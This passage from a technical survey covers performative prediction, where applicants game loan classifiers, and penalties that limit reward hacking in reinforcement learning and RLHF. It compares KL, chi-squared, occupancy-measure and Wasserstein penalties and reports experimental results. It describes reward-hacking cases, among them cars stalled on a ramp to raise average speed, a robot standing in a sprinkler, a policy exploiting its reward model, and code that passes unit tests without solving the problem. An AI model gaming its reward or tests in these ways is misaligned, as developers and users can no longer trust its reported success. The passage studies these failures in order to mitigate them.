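A second experiment used real loan data with 1,000 agents. Applicants who should not have received loans could change two of their eleven features: age and how many times they had been at least 90 days late with a payment. Conger and colleagues chose this pair because it gave the lowest classification loss, so other pairs may be easier to change. The experiment compared an interaction that pushes everyone apart with one that pushes close neighbours apart but draws distant people together.

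The classifier's overall accuracy was about the same with both interactions, but its errors affected different applicants. Among ineligible applicants the classifier initially rejected, 4 per cent got a loan under the purely repulsive interaction and 10 per cent under the mixed one. Among those it initially accepted by mistake, the shares were 80 and 91 per cent. There is no proof of convergence for these interactions.

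They also tested a method that predicts only how a population's mean will shift. It changes the classifier's parameter at random, records the population's mean after people have responded, fits a straight line to the results and picks the best parameter according to that line. This can fail because different changes in the population can produce the same mean. Suppose everyone has $3,000 and the threshold is $5,000. If everyone adds $500, the mean rises by $500 and nobody passes. The mean also rises by $500 if a quarter of the population adds $2,000, but then that quarter passes.

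In the simulation, the mean-shift method left the classifier's parameter close to 0 and underestimated the effect of the people who split off into a second peak. Ordinary gradient descent moved the threshold to the right and reached a lower loss. The proven convergence rate for this setting was −0.483, which does not guarantee convergence, but the losses approached their final values at a rate of about 0.192. The simulated population followed the KL model, so the result shows what a mean-shift method can miss if people behave that way, but not how often they do.

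### Sensitivity measured by density ratios

A divergence can also limit how strongly a population responds to a classifier, without being a cost to anyone. Mofakhami and colleagues do this with the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(q, p) = Σ (q(x) − p(x))² / p(x).

For the bank whose applicants shift from shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 to shares of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, it is 0.125 + 0.25 + 0 = 0.375. A population is ε-sensitive in this sense if, for any two prediction functions f and f′,

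χ²( D(f′), D(f) ) ≤ ε × the average squared difference between their predictions,

where D(f) is the distribution that results from using f, and the average is over the distribution before anyone responds.

The standard theory of retraining instead uses Wasserstein sensitivity and compares the models' parameters. Comparing predictions makes the new condition useful for neural networks, because a squared error is convex in the prediction even when it isn't convex in the network's parameters. Mofakhami and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable classifier if the set of available prediction functions is convex and

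√(Cε) × M/γ < 1.

Here M is the steepest slope of the loss and γ its minimum curvature, both with respect to the prediction. C limits how much the average squared difference between two models' predictions can shrink when people respond.

The chi-squared divergence is infinite if the first distribution gives positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under the second. Since the condition applies to every pair of models in both orders, all the resulting distributions must have the same support. This means that no classifier can lead people to adopt a feature value that they would never have under another classifier.

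On a space of diameter D, chi-squared sensitivity implies Wasserstein sensitivity with a constant of (D/2)√ε, because the order-1 Wasserstein distance is at most (D/2)√χ². In the bank example, the diameter is 10, so the bound is 3.06, while the actual distance is 0.25. The Wasserstein distance does not bound the chi-squared divergence. If everyone moves from 5 to 5.01, the Wasserstein distance is 0.01 and the chi-squared divergence is infinite.

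Mofakhami and colleagues use such a population to show that Wasserstein sensitivity can't replace the chi-squared condition in their theorem. Everyone has the same feature value, εa, where a is a number between 1 and 3 that depends on the current model. Retraining changes a to 3.75/a, so if a starts at 1.5, it alternates between 1.5 and 2.5 forever. This happens however small ε is, because the prediction is proportional to x/ε, so even a tiny move changes it substantially.

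### Applicants who draw new features

Their example of a population that does meet the condition is the resampling model from the earlier discussion of rescaling. Someone with features x gets a rejection with probability g(x) and then receives one fresh draw from the original distribution p. The new density is

p(x) × ( 1 − g(x) + ḡ ),

where ḡ is the average rejection probability. The density ratio is the expression in brackets, so this is pure reweighting. Values with a below-average chance of rejection become more common, and no new values appear.

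In the theorem, the rejection probability is always between δ and 1, so every density ratio is between δ and 2 − δ. The population is then 1/δ-sensitive, and with squared error the convergence condition becomes (1 − δ)/δ < 1, or δ above 0.5. A weaker guarantee for neural networks, convergence to a neighbourhood of the stable solution, needs δ above about 0.67, so everyone must face at least about a two-thirds chance of rejection, however good their features are. When δ is 0.9, no feature value can become more than 10 per cent more or less common, so little gaming is possible.

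Mofakhami and colleagues tested the theory on a credit-scoring dataset with eleven features and a small neural network. In the simulation, rejected applicants took on the values of another applicant chosen at random, but only for features that are easy to manipulate, such as the number of open credit lines. The results were consistent with the theory, which predicts convergence for δ of 0.7 and 0.9 and makes no prediction for 0.1 or 0.4. Mofakhami and colleagues expect the network to rely less on the easily manipulated features, because the retraining data pair different values of them with the same label.

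Copying only some features can create new combinations. Suppose that half of the applicants have a low income and one credit card, and the other half have a high income and five cards. If a rejected applicant with a low income receives a new number of cards, she may end up with five, a combination that no one had before. The KL divergence from the original population is then infinite. Mofakhami and colleagues avoid this case in their proof by assuming that the redrawn features are independent of the others. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) analyses partial redrawing separately and gives a sensitivity constant of

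(1/δ) × ( 1 + (1 − δ)/(2√δ) ).

At a δ of 0.5, this is 2.71, compared with 2 when people redraw all their features.

The resampling model is less convincing as a description of the rejected social media posts that inspired it. A reworded post is usually close to the original, but in the model the replacement depends on the original only through any features that the person keeps.

### If everyone starts at one point

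We can test whether a KL divergence measures effort by giving every applicant the same features. Suppose they all have a balance of $3,100, the bank's threshold is $5,000, and acceptance is worth 2 units. If raising a balance costs one unit per thousand dollars, each applicant spends 1.9 units to reach the threshold and gets a loan. Under a KL charge, nobody can move, however small the positive charge per nat, because any other distribution has an infinite divergence from the reference.

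If one applicant in a million has 5 thousand dollars, moving all the others to that amount gives a divergence of ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. If one in ten has 5 thousand, the divergence falls to 2.3 nats. But each person who starts with 3.1 thousand dollars still has to find another 1.9 thousand, no matter how many others already have 5 thousand.

Conger and colleagues exclude this case by assuming a smooth reference density that is positive everywhere. The divergence can still become very large when the reference distribution is narrow. If balances follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $100, raising everyone's balance by $1,900 produces a divergence of about 180 nats. If the standard deviation is $10, the divergence is about 18,000 nats, although the applicants' effort is the same. Perdomo and colleagues give an example of performative prediction in which the whole population's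 outcome jumps between 0 and 1 as the model's parameter crosses one half. No smooth density can represent that population exactly.

Interpreting the divergence as effort works better when a bell curve shifts without changing width, because a KL charge can then equal a squared-distance cost. A KL charge might also be reasonable if people can only copy profiles they have seen and rare profiles are hard to find. But it would then measure how hard it is to find an example rather than how hard it is to raise a bank balance.

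### Which behaviour fits which cost

The right cost depends on whether people change the features of a case or change which cases the scorer receives.

| Behaviour | Effect on the features | Better description |
|---|---|---|
| A broker sends the bank more clients who meet its rule | More cases of an existing kind | Reweighting |
| People who expect a rejection stop applying | Fewer cases of an existing kind | Reweighting |
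| A rejected applicant tries again with an independent draw | A replacement from the same distribution | Reweighting |
| An applicant borrows money or changes the income on her form | A new value for the same case | Moving |
| A user rewords a rejected post | A text close to the old one | Moving |

Reweighting describes selective entry and exit even when everyone's features are fixed. If every potential applicant has $3,100, a broker can't find one with $5,000, so the KL divergence is correctly infinite for him. He could lend his clients money, but that would move their features.

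Reweighting describes reapplication only if each attempt is a new draw. A student who retakes an exam draws from the scores she might get herself, so the reference distribution should be her own rather than that of all students. If she always scores between 60 and 70, retaking the exam won't get her a 95, even if many of her classmates score that high.

Even for new draws, the KL divergence can be a poor measure of the actual effort. Suppose that each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, and that a person keeps trying until she succeeds. Her final result follows the original distribution conditioned on success. The divergence of this distribution from the original is ln(1/p), but the expected number of attempts is 1/p.

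| Chance of success per attempt | KL divergence (nats) | Expected attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.69 | 2 |
| 1 in 20 | 3.0 | 20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 1,000 |

If every application has the same fee, the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of nats. Charging a fixed price per nat would make the third case ten times as expensive as the first, when it is actually 500 times as expensive. The divergence is infinite when p is zero, which correctly rules out success, but a charge proportional to it greatly understates the cost of a long search.

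A moving cost suits edits to an application because the result depends on where the applicant started. *Plug-in Performative Optimization* (2023) describes a common version in which people move to the decision boundary if it is within a fixed distance and otherwise stay where they are. That distance can be estimated from the share of people who end up at the boundary, if the original distribution is known. If savings were spread evenly between 0 and 10 thousand dollars and 20 per cent of applicants now have exactly the required 5 thousand, the bank can infer that people can raise their balances by up to 2 thousand dollars.

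## Experiments that replace the usual KL penalty in trained policies

Developers choose the penalty when they train a policy, so they don't have to use a KL divergence between output distributions. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, still measure change by density ratios, but they penalize large ratios more heavily and apply the penalty to the situations a policy reaches as well as to its choices. Wasserstein Policy Regularization, a method from Na and colleagues, uses a distance between tokens instead of density ratios. Some recent training recipes have no penalty for leaving the reference policy.

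### Defining gaming by a broken correlation

In reinforcement learning, gaming a proxy reward is usually called reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues give two reasons it is hard to define. First, if a developer rewarded a model for the opposite of what they wanted, training would make it worse, but nobody would call that gaming, because the reward was never a sensible proxy. Second, a policy that optimises a proxy is rarely the best policy under the true reward, so a definition also has to specify how bad the result must be to count.

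They address both problems by comparing the trained policy with a reference policy. A reward counts as a proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. In *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a talk on the paper, Laidlaw explains that the reference policy represents the behaviour a designer had in mind when writing the reward, or the behaviour that supplied the data for learning it.

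One example is a simulated highway where a few self-driving cars merge with human drivers. The designer wants short commutes but rewards high average speed, which correlates with short commutes when people drive normally. A policy trained on average speed alone stops its car on the on-ramp forever. Traffic on the highway no longer slows down for merging cars, so the average speed rises, but the drivers stuck on the ramp never complete their commutes.

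This definition leaves out milder gaming. A model that learns to flatter its users but also becomes slightly more helpful than the reference policy doesn't count as reward hacking, even if most of the increase in its score comes from the flattery.

### Penalising where a policy ends up

The standard penalty compares action distributions, which are the probabilities that the two policies give to each possible action in the same state. Laidlaw and colleagues compare occupancy measures instead. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in each state taking each action:

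μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ × P(state s and action a at step t),

where the sum runs over all steps from t = 0. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. A policy's total discounted reward, scaled by 1 − γ, is just the average reward under this distribution.

Small changes in actions can add up to a large change in states. Suppose a patient is either well or permanently ill, and one treatment makes a well patient ill. The reference policy chooses that treatment 1 per cent of the time, and a new policy chooses it 2 per cent of the time. With γ at 0.99, the discounted share of time that the patient is ill rises from 50 to 66 per cent. The KL divergence between the two state distributions is 0.057 nats, but the average KL divergence between the action distributions is only 0.0013 nats per step.

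Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar construction to prove a general result about penalties that average an f-divergence, such as the KL or chi-squared divergence, between action distributions. For every such penalty, at any scale, there is an environment in which some policy improves the penalised proxy reward but earns less true reward than the reference policy. In the patient example, a developer could make up for the difference by multiplying the penalty weight by 43, but this would also raise the penalty on harmless changes in treatment.

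### Why chi-squared charges more for rare behaviour

The KL divergence is the average, under the new distribution, of the logarithm of the density ratio. The chi-squared divergence instead averages the ratio minus one, so large ratios count for much more.

| Density ratio | Amount averaged in the KL divergence | Amount averaged in the chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 999 |
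| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 999,999 |

In the earlier heavy-tailed example, rewards with a probability of one in 10¹² became a billion times as common, yet the KL divergence was only 0.0197 nats. The chi-squared divergence for the same change is about one million.

Laidlaw and colleagues also derive a guarantee from the chi-squared divergence. If σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the reference policy, then

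gain in true reward / σ ≥ (1/r) × [ gain in proxy reward / σ̃ − √( (1 − r²) χ² ) ],

where χ² is the divergence of the new policy's occupancy measure from that of the reference.

This is because, when both rewards are rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference, the proxy equals r times the true reward plus an error. Under the reference, this error is uncorrelated with the true reward and has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no policy can raise the average error by more than √((1 − r²)χ²). Any further gain in the proxy must come from the true reward.

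Suppose r is 0.8 and a policy raises the proxy by 2 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the smallest value that allows such a gain, the error accounts for at most 0.6 × √4 = 1.2 of it, so the true reward rises by at least (2 − 1.2)/0.8 = 1 standard deviation. If χ² is 25, the error could account for up to 0.6 × √25 = 3, more than the whole gain, so the true reward may have fallen.

This suggests maximising the average proxy reward minus β√χ², with β = σ̃√(1 − r²). *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this framework, explains that the penalty keeps a policy close to the reference when the proxy is only weakly correlated with the true reward. However, a developer usually doesn't know r. If they believe r is 0.8 when it is really 0.5, they will set β to 0.6σ̃, but the guarantee requires 0.87σ̃.

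The bound is zero for a policy that stays at the reference, so a policy that maximises it exactly can't earn less true reward than the reference. But it might not earn more. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which another policy would improve both rewards but the bound never rises above zero. The guarantee also requires finite variances, so it doesn't cover distributions with the heaviest tails.

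### Five tests against a known true reward

They tested the penalties in five environments where they could measure a true reward that training didn't use.

| Environment | What the policy controls | Flaw in the proxy reward | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Self-driving cars at a highway merge | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Imitates a standard model of human drivers |
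| Pandemic | Lockdown level in a simulated population | Leaves out the political cost of decisions | Imitates hand-written and real government strategies |
| Glucose | Insulin for a simulated diabetes patient | Puts the cost of insulin ahead of health | Imitates a standard insulin controller |
| RLHF | Replies of a 1.4-billion-parameter model | Comes from a small, less robust reward model | The model before reinforcement learning |
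| Gridworld | A robot that waters tomatoes | Also rewards standing in a sprinkler, where all tomatoes look watered | A trained policy with 10 per cent random actions |

Occupancy measures are too complicated to calculate directly in these environments, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, a discriminator, to tell the two policies' states and actions apart. Its output estimates the logarithm of the density ratio, which they use to adjust the reward. The chi-squared penalty exponentiates this estimate, which can make errors huge, so they clip the adjustment and drop the most extreme values when they estimate the divergence. Both steps help stabilise training, but because of them the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to the penalty in the experiments.

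The next table gives the median true reward over five training runs with different random seeds. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | Actions, KL | Actions, chi-squared | Occupancy, KL | Occupancy, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
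| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as for actions | same as for actions |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, the true reward fell far below the reference in all five environments, so every proxy could be hacked. With the same divergence, penalising occupancy did better than penalising actions in the four environments other than RLHF.

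The practical difference was largest for glucose. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference at each step has a similar action distribution and saves money, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. At best, penalties on actions left the patient about as well off as the reference did. Policies trained with occupancy penalties scored close to the −43.4 achieved by a policy trained directly on the true reward. The choice of divergence mattered much less here than in the gridworld, where the large improvement required changing the divergence as well as penalizing occupancy instead of actions.

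The table's occupancy columns cover states and actions together, but Laidlaw and colleagues also tried penalising states alone. In the pandemic simulation, doing this with the KL divergence gave the best policy, at −10.24, and chi-squared did worse. In the traffic simulation, chi-squared on states alone reached only −2.18, barely above the reference. The KL divergence had a median of −1.34, but the standard deviation across seeds was 22.6, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong.

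All these figures use whichever tested penalty weight gave the highest true reward. A developer who can't measure the true reward can't choose a weight this way and needs a penalty that works over a wide range of weights. In the RLHF experiment, the chi-squared penalty improved on the reference at every tested weight from 0.0008 to 0.08, while the KL penalty did so only at 0.025 and 0.08.

The true reward for RLHF is the score of a larger reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train a policy on it because they found that, with enough optimisation, a policy could game that model too. As another check, they had GPT-4o mini compare the trained models' replies with those of the reference. The median win rate was 52.8 per cent with chi-squared and 51.5 per cent with KL. The five chi-squared runs fell between 52.0 and 54.0 per cent, while the KL runs ranged from 11.9 to 53.8 per cent because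 one policy had hacked the reward. The evidence for chi-squared in language models is therefore mainly that its results are more consistent, and it comes from five runs with one small model.

### Why the two distributions coincide for language models

RLHF usually treats a prompt as the state and the whole reply as a single action. The prompts come from a fixed dataset, so the policy doesn't affect which prompts occur. When we divide one policy's occupancy measure by another's, the probability of the prompt cancels, leaving the ratio of the probabilities the two policies give the reply. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the action and occupancy penalties are equal in this setting for any f-divergence.

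We can also treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state. The KL penalties are still equal, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text, and the text's log probability is a sum over those tokens.

The chi-squared divergence doesn't add up over tokens in this way. If a policy raises ten tokens from a probability of 0.5 to certainty, each token has a chi-squared divergence of 1, for a total of 10. But the whole reply is 2¹⁰ times as probable, so its chi-squared divergence is 1,023. Laidlaw and colleagues penalise the ratio for the whole reply. A chi-squared penalty on each token separately would be much weaker for long replies.

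They expect the action and occupancy penalties to differ once developers train language models over several turns of conversation or with tools. This depends on what counts as the state. If it is the full transcript, random replies from a user or a tool don't make the KL penalties differ, because the probabilities of those replies cancel, just as the prompt's does. The penalties differ if the state is something outside the transcript, such as the contents of a user's files, because many different transcripts can leave the same files behind.

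### Giving tokens a distance

A chi-squared penalty, like a KL penalty, doesn't depend on how similar two outputs are. Na and colleagues' example with the picture of a cat shows what a token distance adds. Suppose the reference policy says "cat" 98 per cent of the time, "kitten" 1 per cent and "table" 1 per cent. One trained policy moves 49 percentage points from "cat" to "kitten", and another moves the same amount from "cat" to "table". Both trained policies have a KL divergence of 1.62 nats and a chi-squared divergence of about 24 from the reference. If "kitten" is 0.2 units from "cat" and "table" is 1 unit away, the transport cost is 0.098 for the first policy and 0.49 for the second.

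Na and colleagues measure the distances between tokens using the starting model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. At each position in a reply, they compute the transport cost between the trained policy's next-token distribution and the reference's. They then maximise the average reward minus β times the sum of these costs.

Finding the exact transport cost requires solving a linear programme over the whole vocabulary at every position. Na and colleagues instead use a smoothed version, often called the Sinkhorn distance:

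minimum over couplings P of [ Σ P(i, j) C(i, j) − H(P)/λ ],

where C(i, j) is the distance between tokens i and j, and H(P) is the entropy of the coupling, which is higher when the plan spreads probability over more routes. This term makes the problem much quicker to solve. Its effect shrinks as λ grows, and the experiments use a λ of 100.

### How a transport cost becomes a charge on each token

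Standard reinforcement learning algorithms need a penalty for each token the policy produces, but a transport cost applies to a whole distribution. The dual of the transport problem provides a penalty for each token. It assigns a number φ(i) to each token of the trained policy and a number ψ(j) to each token of the reference, where φ(i) + ψ(j) is at most C(i, j) in the version without smoothing. The maximum of the average φ plus the average ψ equals the transport cost.

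If the reference always outputs "cat", we can set ψ for "cat" to 0, and the solution for φ is then 0 for "cat", 0.2 for "kitten" and 1 for "table". Training subtracts βφ from the reward for the token the policy produced, whereas the KL version subtracts β times the logarithm of that token's density ratio.

With smoothing, the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm finds these numbers. It sets K(i, j) = e^(−λC(i, j)) and repeats two updates until the values settle:

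u(i) = π(i) / Σ K(i, j) v(j), summed over j,

v(j) = π_ref(j) / Σ K(i, j) u(i), summed over i.

Then φ(i) = ln u(i)/λ. Na and colleagues print this formula with a minus sign, which contradicts their derivation and would reward the policy for leaving the reference. The sign in their training code is probably right, since they report that their penalty rises with the KL penalty.

They treat the rest of the dual formula as a constant, although it depends on the text so far and therefore on the policy's earlier choices. As a result, the penalty on a token reflects how that token changes the transport cost at its own position but omits part of its effect on the transport costs at later positions.

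To save time and memory, they store distances only from each token to its 512 nearest neighbours and treat all other distances as infinite. Beyond those neighbours, the penalty no longer distinguishes a somewhat unrelated word from a completely unrelated one. They also keep only the 128 most likely tokens from each policy, plus the token it produced, and pool the remaining probability.

### Win rates and computing costs

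Na and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts and to answer users in dialogue. GPT-4 compared the resulting model's outputs with those of the starting model and of a model trained with the usual KL penalty. Each figure below is the percentage of comparisons won, averaged over five rounds of 50 prompts.

| Penalty | Summaries, against starting model | Summaries, against KL | Dialogue, against starting model | Dialogue, against KL |
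|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 84.8 | | 82.8 | |
| KL with the arguments swapped | 31.6 | 4.0 | 80.8 | 56.4 |
| Chi-squared | 90.4 | 54.0 | 79.6 | 34.4 |
| Wasserstein | 92.4 | 60.8 | 85.2 | 61.6 |

The Wasserstein penalty did best in all four comparisons, including against three other divergences that Na and colleagues tested. Chi-squared beat KL on summaries but clearly lost to it on dialogue. This doesn't contradict Laidlaw and colleagues' results, because Na and colleagues apply chi-squared to each token separately.

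The win rate against KL was lower for other models, at 56.0 per cent for dialogue with Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat and 53.2 per cent for summaries with Gemma-7B. With 250 comparisons, chance would often move a win rate by 3 percentage points, so the Gemma-7B result is weak evidence of an advantage. The five rounds used new prompts and replies but no new training runs, so they don't show how much the results vary between training runs.

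CodeGemma-7B solved 8.79 per cent of the programming problems in APPS at the first attempt when trained with the Wasserstein penalty, 8.32 per cent when trained with the KL penalty, and 7.84 per cent before reinforcement learning.

Computing the penalty took 0.117 hours per thousand training steps, up from 0.005. Total training time rose by only 2.5 per cent, from 4.48 to 4.59 hours, because generating replies and updating the model take most of the time. Peak memory use on one processor rose from 64 to 79 gigabytes, mostly because of the stored distances.

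Na and colleagues first tried another way of computing the dual, in which a separate network called a critic learns φ during training. Some image generators compute Wasserstein distances this way. Na and colleagues report that this method restrained the policy too little and led to worse results, but they give no figures.

The results also depend on how many rounds of updates the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm runs. For summaries, the win rate against KL was 60.8 per cent with the default ten rounds but 32.8 per cent with five, a drop that Na and colleagues attribute to the algorithm stopping too early. With 30 rounds it was 53.6 per cent, although more rounds should give a more accurate transport cost. Part of the method's advantage may therefore come from tuning or chance.

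### Preference is not a test for gaming

Laidlaw and colleagues measure gaming as they define it, by comparing the proxy with a separate true reward and showing what happens without a penalty. Na and colleagues measure which replies GPT-4 prefers. A better win rate could mean that the policy exploited fewer errors in the reward model, that the penalty left more room for real improvement, or that the policy learned habits that both the reward model and GPT-4 overrate. The programming test doesn't distinguish between these explanations either, because it measures what the training rewarded, which is passing unit tests.

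Their comparison of the penalties suggests that extra room may be part of the explanation. After scaling, the Wasserstein and KL penalties during training had a correlation of 0.917, but the Wasserstein penalty was usually lower. In one reply, the trained model wrote "fairs" where the reference favoured a close variant, and the KL penalty was large while the Wasserstein penalty was small. The smaller penalty is useful if the variant is harmless, but it could also help a policy exploit a rare close variant that the reward model overrates.

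A distance between tokens also doesn't measure how far apart whole answers are. Suppose a reference policy nearly always begins its answer to a question with "Yes" and then argues for it, but on rare occasions begins with "No" and argues the opposite. If a trained policy always begins with "No" and then continues as the reference would have, the penalty counts only the distance between those two words. The KL divergence likewise increases only at the first position. A transport cost between complete answers would need a measure of distance between answers.

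Na and colleagues used an automatic measure called BERTScore to check how well the penalties track similarity in meaning between whole replies. A lower Wasserstein penalty went with greater similarity, but the correlations were only 0.22 for summaries and 0.17 for dialogue, compared with 0.17 and 0.02 for the KL penalty. The Wasserstein penalty does better by this measure but still accounts for less than 5 per cent of the variation in similarity.

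### Recipes that keep, move or drop the KL penalty

Many developers now train models on rewards that a program can verify, such as whether code passes unit tests or a mathematical answer is correct. A common algorithm for this, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), draws several replies to each prompt and gives each one an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes replies with positive advantages more likely.

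Recent papers differ on whether this objective includes a KL penalty. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) penalizes change from a frozen copy of the starting model. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) does the same to prevent severe deviation. *CLIPO* (2026) includes the penalty to keep training stable, then omits it from later formulas to simplify them, though training may still have used it. *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) gives an objective without the penalty. These papers don't show how many developers use each form.

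Even when GRPO keeps the KL penalty, β no longer has a fixed value in units of reward, because the algorithm divides rewards by their standard deviation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If the policy is right half of the time, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the difference between right and wrong becomes 2. If it is right 1 per cent of the time, the standard deviation is about 0.1 and the difference becomes about 10. The same β is then five times smaller relative to the original reward, so the policy can move further from the reference to gain a correct answer on a hard prompt. If every reply in a group has the same score, all the advantages are zero and only the KL penalty affects the update, pulling the policy back towards the reference.

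The reference policy can also change during training. *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2025) allows it to be either fixed or a moving average of recent policies. A moving reference reduces the penalty for slow change. Suppose rewards follow a bell curve and training raises their average by 4 standard deviations in a hundred equal steps. The final divergence from the original policy is 8 nats. If the reference caught up after every step, the divergence would never exceed 0.0008 nats. A moving average catches up more slowly, so the penalty would be in between.

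Training recipes that drop the KL penalty usually still limit the size of each update. Clipping removes the incentive to change a probability by more than a set proportion, often 20 per cent, from its value in the copy of the policy that produced the latest replies. It does not penalize the total change over training, because each new batch comes from a newer copy and the limit is then measured from that copy. At 20 per cent per update, a token could become a thousand times as probable after 38 updates.

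Without the KL penalty, the objective also no longer favours policies that resemble the reference. Suppose a model solves a programming problem properly in 9 per cent of its attempts, and in another 1 per cent it writes code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Both kinds of code earn a reward of 1. With a KL penalty and a fixed reward, exponential tilting makes both more common but keeps the ratio at nine to one. Without the penalty, every policy that always passes the tests scores equally well, whether it solves the problem nine times out of ten or never. The starting model still affects which of these policies training finds, because the algorithm can only reinforce code that the policy writes.
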